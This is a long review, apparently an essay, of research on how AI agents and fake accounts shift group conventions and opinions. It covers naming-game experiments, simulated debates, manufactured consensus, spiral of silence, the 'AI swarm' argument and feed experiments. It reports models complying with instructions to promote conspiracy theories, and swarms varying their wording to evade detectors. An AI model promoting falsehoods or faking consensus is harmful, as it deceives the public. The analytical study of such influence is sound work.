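A few agents seemed to help people agree, intermediate numbers made agreement harder, and a large majority of agents restored it, but around a different way of describing the figure. When there were only three agents, they tended to move towards the people's descriptions, although with so few agents this could be chance. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them. The group with three agents ended up with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with 18 with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

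Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition, as the number of people in each condition shows. This is a serious weakness because members of a group influence each other for 40 rounds, so two groups with the same mix might get very different results by chance. For example, a player who happened to think of a good description early could make the whole group agree more. The significance tests compare results within these particular groups, so they can't show how much results normally vary between such groups.

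Two further groups, each with eight agents and 16 people, make the disruption at one-third somewhat more believable. The agents in these groups had extra instructions. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to imitate their partners more, agreement did not differ significantly from the original group's low level. When they told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by another 9.6%. In another group, a smaller model replaced the original one and the score rose to 0.725, so the disruption may depend on the model as much as on the number of agents. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller model's inconsistent wording, which gave people less to converge on.

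Chen and colleagues also report that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words. This score adjusts for group size, so 50% would mean that each agent contributed as much as each person. A score of 60.7% means that, when the words in the final vocabulary first appeared, each agent used them about one and a half times as often as each person did. Since there were twice as many people, the agents' actual share of those early uses was probably closer to 44%.

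The same agents scored about 36% on a similar measure for ideas instead of words, which is less influence than their share of the group would suggest. They did not overtake people until the group was half AI. When the group was 75% AI, they scored 100%, meaning every lasting idea had started with them.

The agents did not need a plan to influence people. They began with similar descriptions because they were copies of one model, and they changed their wording less than people did. These shared habits worked a little like commitment. People resisted at first, and said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with 18 agents, that reluctance disappeared, perhaps because of pressure to conform, but the people there also agreed less with the final description. That group had only six people, so this is weak evidence about how people in general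 would react.

### Simulated political opinions

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, studied political views instead of names, with no human participants. They gave language models the histories of 200 Reddit users and had them discuss abortion, Brexit, capitalism and feminism for 50 rounds. They repeated the discussions with 80 more agents, about 29% of the total, which always argued against the side that had started with more support.

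| Topic | Support for the agents' side without them | With 80 agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% | 33.2 |
| Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% | 21.5 |
| Abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% | 12.5 |
| Feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

In a separate test on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did, and the effect grew with 80 and 160. He and colleagues call this a critical mass, but it differs from the one in the naming game because the agents' side did not win a majority on any of the four topics, even with 80 agents, and there was no sudden switch. The threshold may only be the point at which a gradual effect became large enough to detect.

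He and colleagues suggest that the agents had more success where the initial consensus was weaker, but their figures don't fit this well. Without the agents, 89.4% of the simulated people favoured capitalism and 79.5% favoured feminism, yet opinion on capitalism moved far more. The language model's leanings might explain the difference, as they did for renewable energy in De Marzo and colleagues' study.

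When the 80 agents left the abortion discussion after round 10, their side finished only 1 point higher than it would have without them. When they left after round 30, it finished 5.5 points higher. He and colleagues describe the second result as equivalent to keeping the agents until the end, but 5.5 points is less than half of the 12.5 points in the main experiment on the same topic. Some of the shift may therefore persist after the agents leave, which would make it harder to trace back to them.

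These results are weak evidence of how many accounts it would take to change real people's minds, because simulated people can respond far more strongly than real ones, as they did in the rerun of Facebook's election experiment.

### From names to beliefs

In Centola and colleagues' experiment, participants had no reason to care whether the woman in the picture was called Emma or Mary, and they lost money when they disagreed. But someone with a view on abortion already prefers one side, and usually loses no money by disagreeing with a stranger.

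Centola and colleagues' model can allow for people preferring one name, by weighing how often they have heard each name against how much they like it. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% can change the convention. Solving the model with a mild preference for the old name gives a critical mass of about 29%, up from 24%. If people like the old name twice as much as the new one, the critical mass rises to a little over 40%.

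Even this calculation assumes that people will abandon an option they prefer if enough others do. That is reasonable for a convention, since a word is of little use if nobody else uses it, but less so for a religious belief or a policy that affects someone's income. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to apply everywhere, and note that emotional attachment to an established behaviour can add resistance.

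*Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes simulations in which partisan divisions made it harder for committed people to overturn a consensus. If members of one party mostly hear from each other, a committed minority that is large enough in the whole population may still be too small inside that party.

Historical examples do not settle the matter. Xie and colleagues observe that the American civil rights movement began to grow shortly after Black Americans passed 10% of the population. But their share had been above 10% throughout the nineteenth century, and belonging to a demographic group doesn't mean that a person never changes their mind. Flint and colleagues cite estimates for real social changes from 0.3% to 40%, a range so wide that almost any successful movement would seem to confirm the theory.

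The thresholds are most likely to carry over to the parts of politics that work like conventions. For example, which term people use for a social group, and whether they mention their vote at work, depend heavily on what others do. A committed minority might change such a norm without changing anyone's private opinion.

### What critical mass implies for "easier"

A committed minority needs to know almost nothing about individuals. Centola and colleagues' confederates met random partners and typed the same name every time. But an influencer needs to know things about the group, such as how firmly people prefer the existing convention and how much past experience they draw on. An influencer may be able to learn these things. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues (2021) in which measurable features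 of a group predicted its tipping point.

In the election example, a weak push on everyone became more decisive as the electorate grew. A committed minority, however, has to grow with the group, because the critical mass is a share of its members. In Centola and colleagues' model, that share hardly changes between 1,000 people and 100,000. A quarter of a 24-person group is six accounts, while a quarter of a platform with ten million users is 2.5 million. Small communities, such as a local forum or a professional mailing list, are therefore much easier targets than a whole country.

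AI can reduce the number of accounts needed because automated accounts can post far more often than people. In the experiment with people, everyone spoke equally often. If committed accounts post ten times as often as everyone else, about 3% of accounts can produce a quarter of the messages. In simulations by Mistry and colleagues, committed people who communicated a great deal needed only about a tenth of the usual numbers. In He and colleagues' simulation, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 simulated people raised support for its side from 10.4% to 42.9%. A platform that controls who sees each post could therefore achieve with one account what an outsider would need many accounts to achieve. However, real readers may notice that the same few accounts keep posting and give them less weight.

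When there were too few confederates, they had almost no effect on the group. The few people they converted went back to the established name over the course of the game. By contrast, a small push on an average usually produces a small result.

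## How the appearance of agreement changes opinions

Players in the naming game gain by matching one another, so it makes sense for them to adopt a name they keep hearing. People reading comments under a news story have no such incentive, but apparent agreement can still change what they think or say. They judge what most others think, or the perceived consensus, from the opinions they happen to see, so someone who controls enough accounts can change it without first persuading anybody.

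### Why people follow an apparent majority

Suppose a woman who supports a new bus lane opens a local forum and finds eight comments, all against it. She may suspect that the commenters know something she doesn't, and become less sure of her view. Psychologists call this informational influence, because she treats other people's opinions as evidence. She may instead agree with them so that her neighbours won't think badly of her, which is normative influence. Or she may keep supporting the bus lane but say nothing.

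In a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people answered an easy perceptual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in 37% of trials, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). Their answers alone don't show whether they doubted what they saw or just wanted to fit in.

The difference matters when people act in private. If the woman now believes that the bus lane will cause traffic jams, she will probably vote against it. If she only wanted to avoid an argument, she can still vote for it in a secret ballot. But her silence still affects others, because the next reader finds eight comments against the bus lane and none in favour.

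### Five people or one person five times

Agreement is good evidence when people have reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true, and each commenter is right about such claims 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each independent comment supporting the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 9, so one comment raises the probability to 21%. Five comments multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which raises the probability to 88%.

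If one person formed a view and four others repeated it, their five comments are only as much evidence as one, so the probability should be 21%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that any number of perfectly correlated votes counts as one vote. If all five accounts belong to an operator who would have posted the same claim whether or not it was true, they provide no evidence, and the probability should stay at 10%. A reader who thinks the accounts are five independent people will still arrive at 88%.

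Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating agreement between sources as independent corroboration (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). It seems to be common. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) cites human studies in which repeated statements from one source made agreement seem wider.

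An operator with many accounts doesn't need to know anything about a reader to benefit when that reader mistakes posts from one source for independent agreement. The reader sees what the accounts post but not who controls them, and can't tell from the posts alone whether five people agree because they are right or because they share a source.

But even a little suspicion should make a large difference. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that all the comments come from one operator who would promote the claim whether or not it is true, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The table shows the probability the reader should then assign to the claim.

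| Comments, all supporting the claim | If certainly independent | With a 10% suspicion of one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 18% |
| 3 | 59% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 21% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 12% |

To a reader with this suspicion, ten comments that agree are less convincing than three. Ten independent people who are each right 70% of the time would all agree only about 3% of the time, whereas one operator's accounts would always agree. The more accounts agree without a single dissenter, the more likely they are to have a common source. Sasahara and colleagues similarly calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest in about 61% of cases. Unanimity is less suspicious when a question is easy, since competent people will agree anyway.

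### Experiments with several AI agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of AI agents matters when the arguments stay the same. In the study, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. All participants read the same scripted arguments, but when there were several agents, they took turns presenting them.

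People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not persuade people significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents made some people feel that their freedom to decide was under threat, so they resisted, a response psychologists call reactance.

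The evidence that five agents backfired is weak, though. Each group had only about 30 people, and the only significant difference in movement towards the opposing agents was between three agents and one, so five may have been about as persuasive as three. When asked how the agents had influenced them, 18% of people who faced one opposing agent described at least some change of opinion, compared with 29% for three and 37% for five. When the agents agreed with participants, five also made people's existing views more extreme than three did.

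The agents seem to have influenced people mainly through pressure to conform, known as normative influence. The share of people who said they felt pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. People did not find the arguments noticeably more convincing when more agents presented them, and ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. Some of the pressure may have come from the agent hosting the discussion, which pointed out that the others all agreed.

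*The More, The Stronger?* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which people discussed two paintings with either one agent or five. Five agents shifted opinions significantly more than one. The experiment didn't test three agents, so it can't show whether a smaller group would have worked just as well.

Tsuchiya and Baba studied questions with right answers. In their main study, 260 people in Asia read short profiles and predicted, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers, each correct in 70% of cases, and could change their answer. Three advisers improved people's accuracy more than one did in two of the three tasks, but five gave no further benefit.

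Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer differed from the majority's switched 84% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 44% if one dissented. When people had been right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 60% if one dissented. Whether the advisers agreed depended on the case and was not randomly assigned, so differences between the cases may explain some of these gaps.

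Some participants took agreement as evidence that the majority was right. One wrote that after the AI repeatedly disagreed with them, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Others said they felt they had to go along.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how they agreed. Each of the 127 participants discussed a factual question and a question of values over four rounds. For some people, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, one agent opposed it at first, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

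On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest, by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 SD more than gradual agreement did, and a lone opponent changed them least. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Gradual agreement had a stronger effect on confidence, which ended about 0.8 SD higher than among people who had faced a lone opponent. Lee and Lee think that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information hasn't changed. But some participants suspected that the agents had staged the change, and resisted it.

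The opinion figures count movement in either direction, and some people moved away from the agents' position. People who faced three opponents also presumably read more arguments against their view than people who faced one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of the arguments as cleanly as Song and colleagues' experiment does.

These results are consistent with each other if the first few agents add most of the influence. Three or five agents could then have more influence than one, without five having more than three. The kind of question probably matters too. When a question has a right answer, agreement is a useful clue, and people seem to use it. Agreement on a social issue mostly creates pressure, which people with settled views may resent. Few people have a settled view of a painting they have just seen, which might explain why five agents changed opinions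 about paintings. With such small groups, some of the differences between the studies could also be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that hearing a few extra voices often has little effect on opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three messages from their peers on topics such as universal basic income, and the overall distribution of opinions hardly changed. The messages did not necessarily agree with one another, so the study did not directly test the effect of consensus. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), which used simulated people, found no reliable advantage in spreading the same amount of exposure over several sources.

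Participants in the experiments with AI agents knew that they were dealing with AI. Song and colleagues think this explains why agreement did not make the arguments more credible, since people may regard several agents as one system repeating itself. People would not have this reason to dismiss agreement among accounts that pose as separate people, so the experiments may understate informational influence from hidden bots. The experiments may also overstate the total effect, because participants had agreed to read everything the agents wrote, while someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a thread.

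### One false upvote

Online, people often judge agreement from a score without reading what anyone thinks. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of false scores on a large news-sharing site. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or neither.

Dizikes (2013) reports in *Views you can use?* that one false upvote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted the comment, 66 would after the false upvote. The effect lasted because later viewers saw those extra upvotes too. Comments given a false upvote ended up with average ratings 25% higher than the others.

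Downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some people added another downvote, but others upvoted the comment to correct what they saw as an unfair score, and the two responses cancelled out. False upvotes prompted no similar correction. People seem to object more to undeserved criticism than to undeserved praise, so it may be easier to make an opinion look popular than unpopular.

The effect appeared for comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not for those on economics, IT, general news or entertainment. *Meta*, a forum post about the experiment, points out that the site did not sort comments by popularity. On a site that does, a false upvote might have a larger effect because it would also give the comment more readers.

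False votes could also raise a comment's score by attracting supporters who would not otherwise have voted, without changing anyone's judgement. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the false votes brought in more voters, but the researchers found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the comments differently. Approving of a comment is still a small step compared with changing one's mind about a policy.

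A more recent experiment on Reddit found that signs of approval do not reliably change behaviour. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, selected 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of their writers a small award from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. When a bot said that it had chosen the winner by lottery, people posted slightly less, though this may be a chance result because the researchers made many comparisons. These findings do not contradict those of Muchnik and colleagues, who measured how other people rated a comment rather than what its writer did next.

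### The spiral of silence

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence theory in 1974. She argued that people who think they are outnumbered stop voicing their opinion because they fear isolation. Their side then looks smaller than it is, so more of its supporters fall silent. If one side is much louder, its view can look like the consensus even when most people privately reject it. The theory allows for some people who speak up however outnumbered they feel.

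Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, collected 439 survey responses from members of twelve political communities on Reddit. People who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote posts that shared their view. People said they silenced themselves less in communities they considered diverse. Because the survey measured beliefs without changing them, it can't prove that feeling outnumbered caused the silence.

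If people speak up less when they feel outnumbered, bots could silence them by making their views seem unpopular. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Are social bots a real threat?* In a highly polarised network, bots making up only 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and how densely the network was connected.

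The bots' effect was smaller than the two-thirds figure may suggest. If the two sides started out about equal, each would presumably win about half the time without bots, so the bots would have raised their side's chances from one-half to two-thirds. An even split would also explain why so few bots were needed, when confederates in Centola and colleagues' experiment had to make up about 25% of the group. Those confederates had to overturn a convention that everyone else shared, while the bots only had to add support to one side of a divided population.

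The simulation also depends on how the people in it are assumed to behave. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, used the same rules in a different network and explained the assumptions behind them. The simulated people become more willing to speak when those around them express the same opinion, and less willing when others express the opposite one. Their private opinions don't change. Cabrera and colleagues cite evidence that what people see online only slightly affects their estimate of overall opinion, so real people may be harder to silence.

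The structure of the network also matters. Cabrera and colleagues found that a minority opinion was more likely to survive somewhere when the network was divided into many small communities, and that adding connections between communities made it more likely that one side would fall silent everywhere. A bot operator might therefore have more success on a platform where everyone sees the same discussion than on one made up of separate groups.

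A false impression of public opinion can have consequences even if nobody's private opinion changes. Zhao and colleagues describe how, after a racist photograph of the governor of Virginia surfaced in 2019, condemnation on social media seemed universal and leading politicians demanded that he resign. A poll later found that more Virginians wanted him to stay than to resign, especially among Black residents. There is no suggestion that bots were responsible, but the case shows how politicians can respond to an apparent consensus that the public does not share.

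### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could exploit all of these responses at once. In the version of their paper published in *Science* in January 2026, they define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

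Schroeder and colleagues call the main danger "synthetic consensus". A swarm could promote the same idea in many communities, in each community's own style, and like its own posts. Readers would then see what looked like agreement among people who normally disagree, which is more convincing than agreement among allies. They might take this as evidence that the idea is true, or as a sign that their peers approve of it. A swarm could also pose as a spontaneous crowd and harass politicians, journalists or researchers until they withdrew from public debate.

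The paper calls these harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments act. The examples it documents are more limited, and none is a swarm by the paper's definition. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models would learn from them. In laboratory research, two of the paper's authors and a colleague showed that language models can shift deeply held beliefs.

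The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, the best-measured campaign the paper describes, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Human operators ran the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits that cost and speed place on human operators.

Lower costs would not necessarily solve the campaign's other problem, which was that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. A swarm would need to reach people who were not already looking for such material. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that agents could do this by mapping social networks and joining communities. Varied writing might also help a swarm evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. The paper proposes an international observatory to collect evidence on such campaigns.

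Schroeder and colleagues also list reasons the harm might be smaller than they fear. People may become more sceptical of unverified posts, move to smaller communities or rely more on professional journalism. Platforms have some incentive to act, because they lose money if users leave.

Scepticism also makes genuine agreement less persuasive. In the earlier example, a 10% suspicion that one operator wrote all five comments reduces their effect from 88% to 21%, even if five honest people wrote them independently. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a fake consensus gives people a reason to doubt real ones.

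## Why attempts to steer whole populations often fail

Steering a group means moving it to an outcome chosen beforehand, such as a win for a particular candidate. This is harder than disturbing the group, which a swarm of fake accounts can do by leaving people unsure what their neighbours think. Almost any disturbance helps an operator who only wants to spread distrust, but winning an election takes a change in the right direction that is large enough on election day.

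### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) provides some of the best evidence on the difference. It describes an online music market where 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could see how the same market developed eight separate times.

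In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, and different worlds produced different hits. The songs that independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and the ones they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs by popularity in a second experiment, instead of scattering them across a grid, success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

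Because the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable populations, Salganik and colleagues conclude that learning more about the songs or the people could not have removed this uncertainty. Someone can change what a group likes without knowing its members, but couldn't predict what the group will end up liking even by studying them.

In a simple model of copying, two songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first few choices are luck, but later listeners copy them. The first song's share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. If someone adds one fake download to that song at the start, its average final share rises from 50% to 67% and its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50% to 75%, so the attempt still fails a quarter of the time. If the fake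 download is added after 100 people have chosen and the songs are level, the chance of finishing ahead rises only from 50% to about 54%.

In the voting example, luck mostly cancelled out because the voters did not watch each other, but here people do, so it accumulates. This probably matters most when people have no settled view, as with a new slogan or an unknown candidate. Averages were much more stable in the models where people were stubborn.

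Luck is less of an obstacle for whoever controls the ranking. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments of this kind, including one in which a song's or story's position on the page had twice the effect of information about other people's choices. In another version, conducted in a supervised computer lab, seeing other people's choices had no detectable effect. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a model of the same market and finds that it becomes entirely predictable if the operator ranks songs by quality. An outsider can also reduce the role of luck by waiting for early results. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) describes algorithms that could identify the winning songs from the first downloads. A campaign that would be satisfied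 with any of twenty slogans might therefore release them all and put its money behind whichever one starts to spread.

### Getting attention

A message cannot influence people who ignore it, and most experiments avoid this problem by paying participants to read it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

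For the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns used AI chatbots that text voters on a candidate's behalf and can hold thousands of conversations a day (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). But one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

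If a campaign texted 100,000 voters and got the same response, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would still be talking an hour later. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the openly persuasive conversation about basic income raised support by 21 percentage points. If the texts had that effect on everyone who replied, the campaign would gain about 357 supporters, or 0.36% of the people it texted. If they had that effect only on people still talking after an hour, the campaign would gain 36 to 71. These figures are probably too high, because some of the people who reply will already be supporters.

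The cost of reaching people also limits how much AI can save a campaign. Simon cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's messages cost almost nothing to generate, so most of that $48 to $75 probably goes on getting people to read them.

### Being believed

Once people do talk to a chatbot, it can convince them even of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when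 the AI argued against it. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

These beliefs were easy to reverse. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants received the correction immediately and had to read it, so it was probably much more effective than a fact-check that appears a week later on another website.

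A model built by someone else may also fail to do what an influencer wants. When the researchers told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds. GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, and more often argued against it. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, so this is a weak obstacle for anyone who can choose between models.

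Trust may be harder to gain outside an experiment. Tadepalli points out that participants trust the AI by default, and that people willing to take part may not hold their beliefs very strongly. In Costello and colleagues' data, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more in both directions. An anonymous social media account does not start with that trust.

### Being passed on

People who have come to believe something don't necessarily repeat it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 people write a social media post about their chosen conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

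| Model | Change in belief, in points out of 100 | Change in share who would post in favour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

Belief rose substantially with the first three models, but none of the three increases in posting was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theories, the share of people who would post in favour of them fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against them rose by 22.2. Among conversations in which the model did as instructed, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as promoting it did. (The ratio is 28 if one includes the refusals, but most of that difference comes from GPT-5.2 arguing the other way.)

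People's posts changed much less than their beliefs did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. An increase of 8 or 9 points would not be trivial if real, though, and the results for Claude and Grok narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

This weakens one of the assumptions behind network amplification. In the models of repeated averaging, people's posts reflect what they currently believe, so every shift in opinion reaches their friends. If people keep a new belief to themselves, the influence stops with them. Conspiracy theories may be an extreme case, because believing in them is embarrassing. Someone a chatbot has persuaded to support a higher minimum wage has less reason to keep quiet. An AI tool that edits people's posts also avoids this obstacle, since it can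 change what they say without changing what they believe.

Even when people share things, most chains of sharing are short. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, analysed about a billion instances of sharing on Twitter and found that the great majority of posts barely spread. Popular posts usually got most of their reach from a single large broadcast, such as a share by an account with a huge following, and less from long chains of people sharing with friends.

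A small drop in people's willingness to share a message can greatly reduce its total reach. If each person who accepts the message brings in another 0.8 people on average, 1,000 initial converts eventually become 5,000, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on adds up to 5. If people share half as often, each convert brings in 0.4 others and the total is about 1,670. An influencer usually cannot know these figures in advance.

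### Rival campaigns

Anyone trying to steer an election will have opponents with access to much the same technology. Suppose candidates A and B are level among 10,000 voters, and a shared random swing with an SD of 2 points affects everyone, as in the earlier voting example. If only A campaigns, and raises each voter's probability of choosing A by 1 point, A's chance of winning increases from 50% to about 69%. If B also campaigns, and lowers that probability by 0.8 points, A can expect only 20 more votes than with no campaigning and wins about 54% of the time.

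A's campaign has gained 100 votes and B's has won back 80, so together they have influenced individuals a good deal but barely changed the result. Neither can safely stop, because if A gave up while B continued, for example, A's chance of winning would fall to about 35%.

Researchers could easily miss this cancellation in an experiment. If they withheld A's messages from a random sample of voters, they would still measure a full one-point effect, because B's messages reach both the people who see A's and the people who don't. A randomised trial can therefore show a strong effect even when the total vote barely changes.

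Rival campaigns cancel out only if they are about equally strong and reach similar people. A local campaign may face no organised opposition, and users can hardly counter a slant in a platform's editing tool if they haven't noticed it. Arguing for the truth may also be an advantage. Costello and colleagues think that bots debunking conspiracy theories could beat bots promoting them, even if both are equally good at changing beliefs, because people are more willing to repeat what they hear from the debunking bots.

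### Influence operations and feeds outside the laboratory

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked American Twitter users' survey answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds, and detected no effect from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on the platform. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who mostly needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump. These users also saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

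The study was observational and covered only one platform, so it cannot rule out a small effect, or an effect through news coverage of the campaign. But it suggests that the operation failed at the first step, because it mostly reached people who already agreed with it.

Later operations have used AI without obviously doing better. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models covered five. As Tadepalli recounts, none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, presumably because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the more successful ones may be harder to catch.

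Experiments with social media feeds have had mixed results. In autumn 2020, academics working with Meta changed what some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw around the US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people whose algorithmic feeds were replaced with chronological ones for three months spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change detectably. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that reducing people's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on their attitudes either.

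Two later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down people's feeds during the 2024 campaign. Over ten days, moving these posts down made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and moving them up made people feel about 2 degrees colder. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed made people's policy priorities and some of their other political views more conservative, but did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

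The results may differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Switching to a chronological feed alters many things at once, and their effects may partly cancel, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to affect hostility. The studies also measured different outcomes. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only party identification and hostility, their experiment would have looked like another null result. The platform and the year may matter too, since people in late 2020 were hearing about the election from many sources.

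Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in some of their views, but those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. This is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off therefore might not undo its effect on users' opinions.

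### The dispute over missing evidence

In the autumn of 2026, several writers tried to explain why AI that beats champion debaters in experiments had had so little visible effect on politics. Simon expects bottlenecks such as limited attention to constrain AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that the experiments make persuasion unusually easy and that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world.

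Tadepalli's main example is the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and about 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had been changing minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, because the polls would have partly missed a late swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

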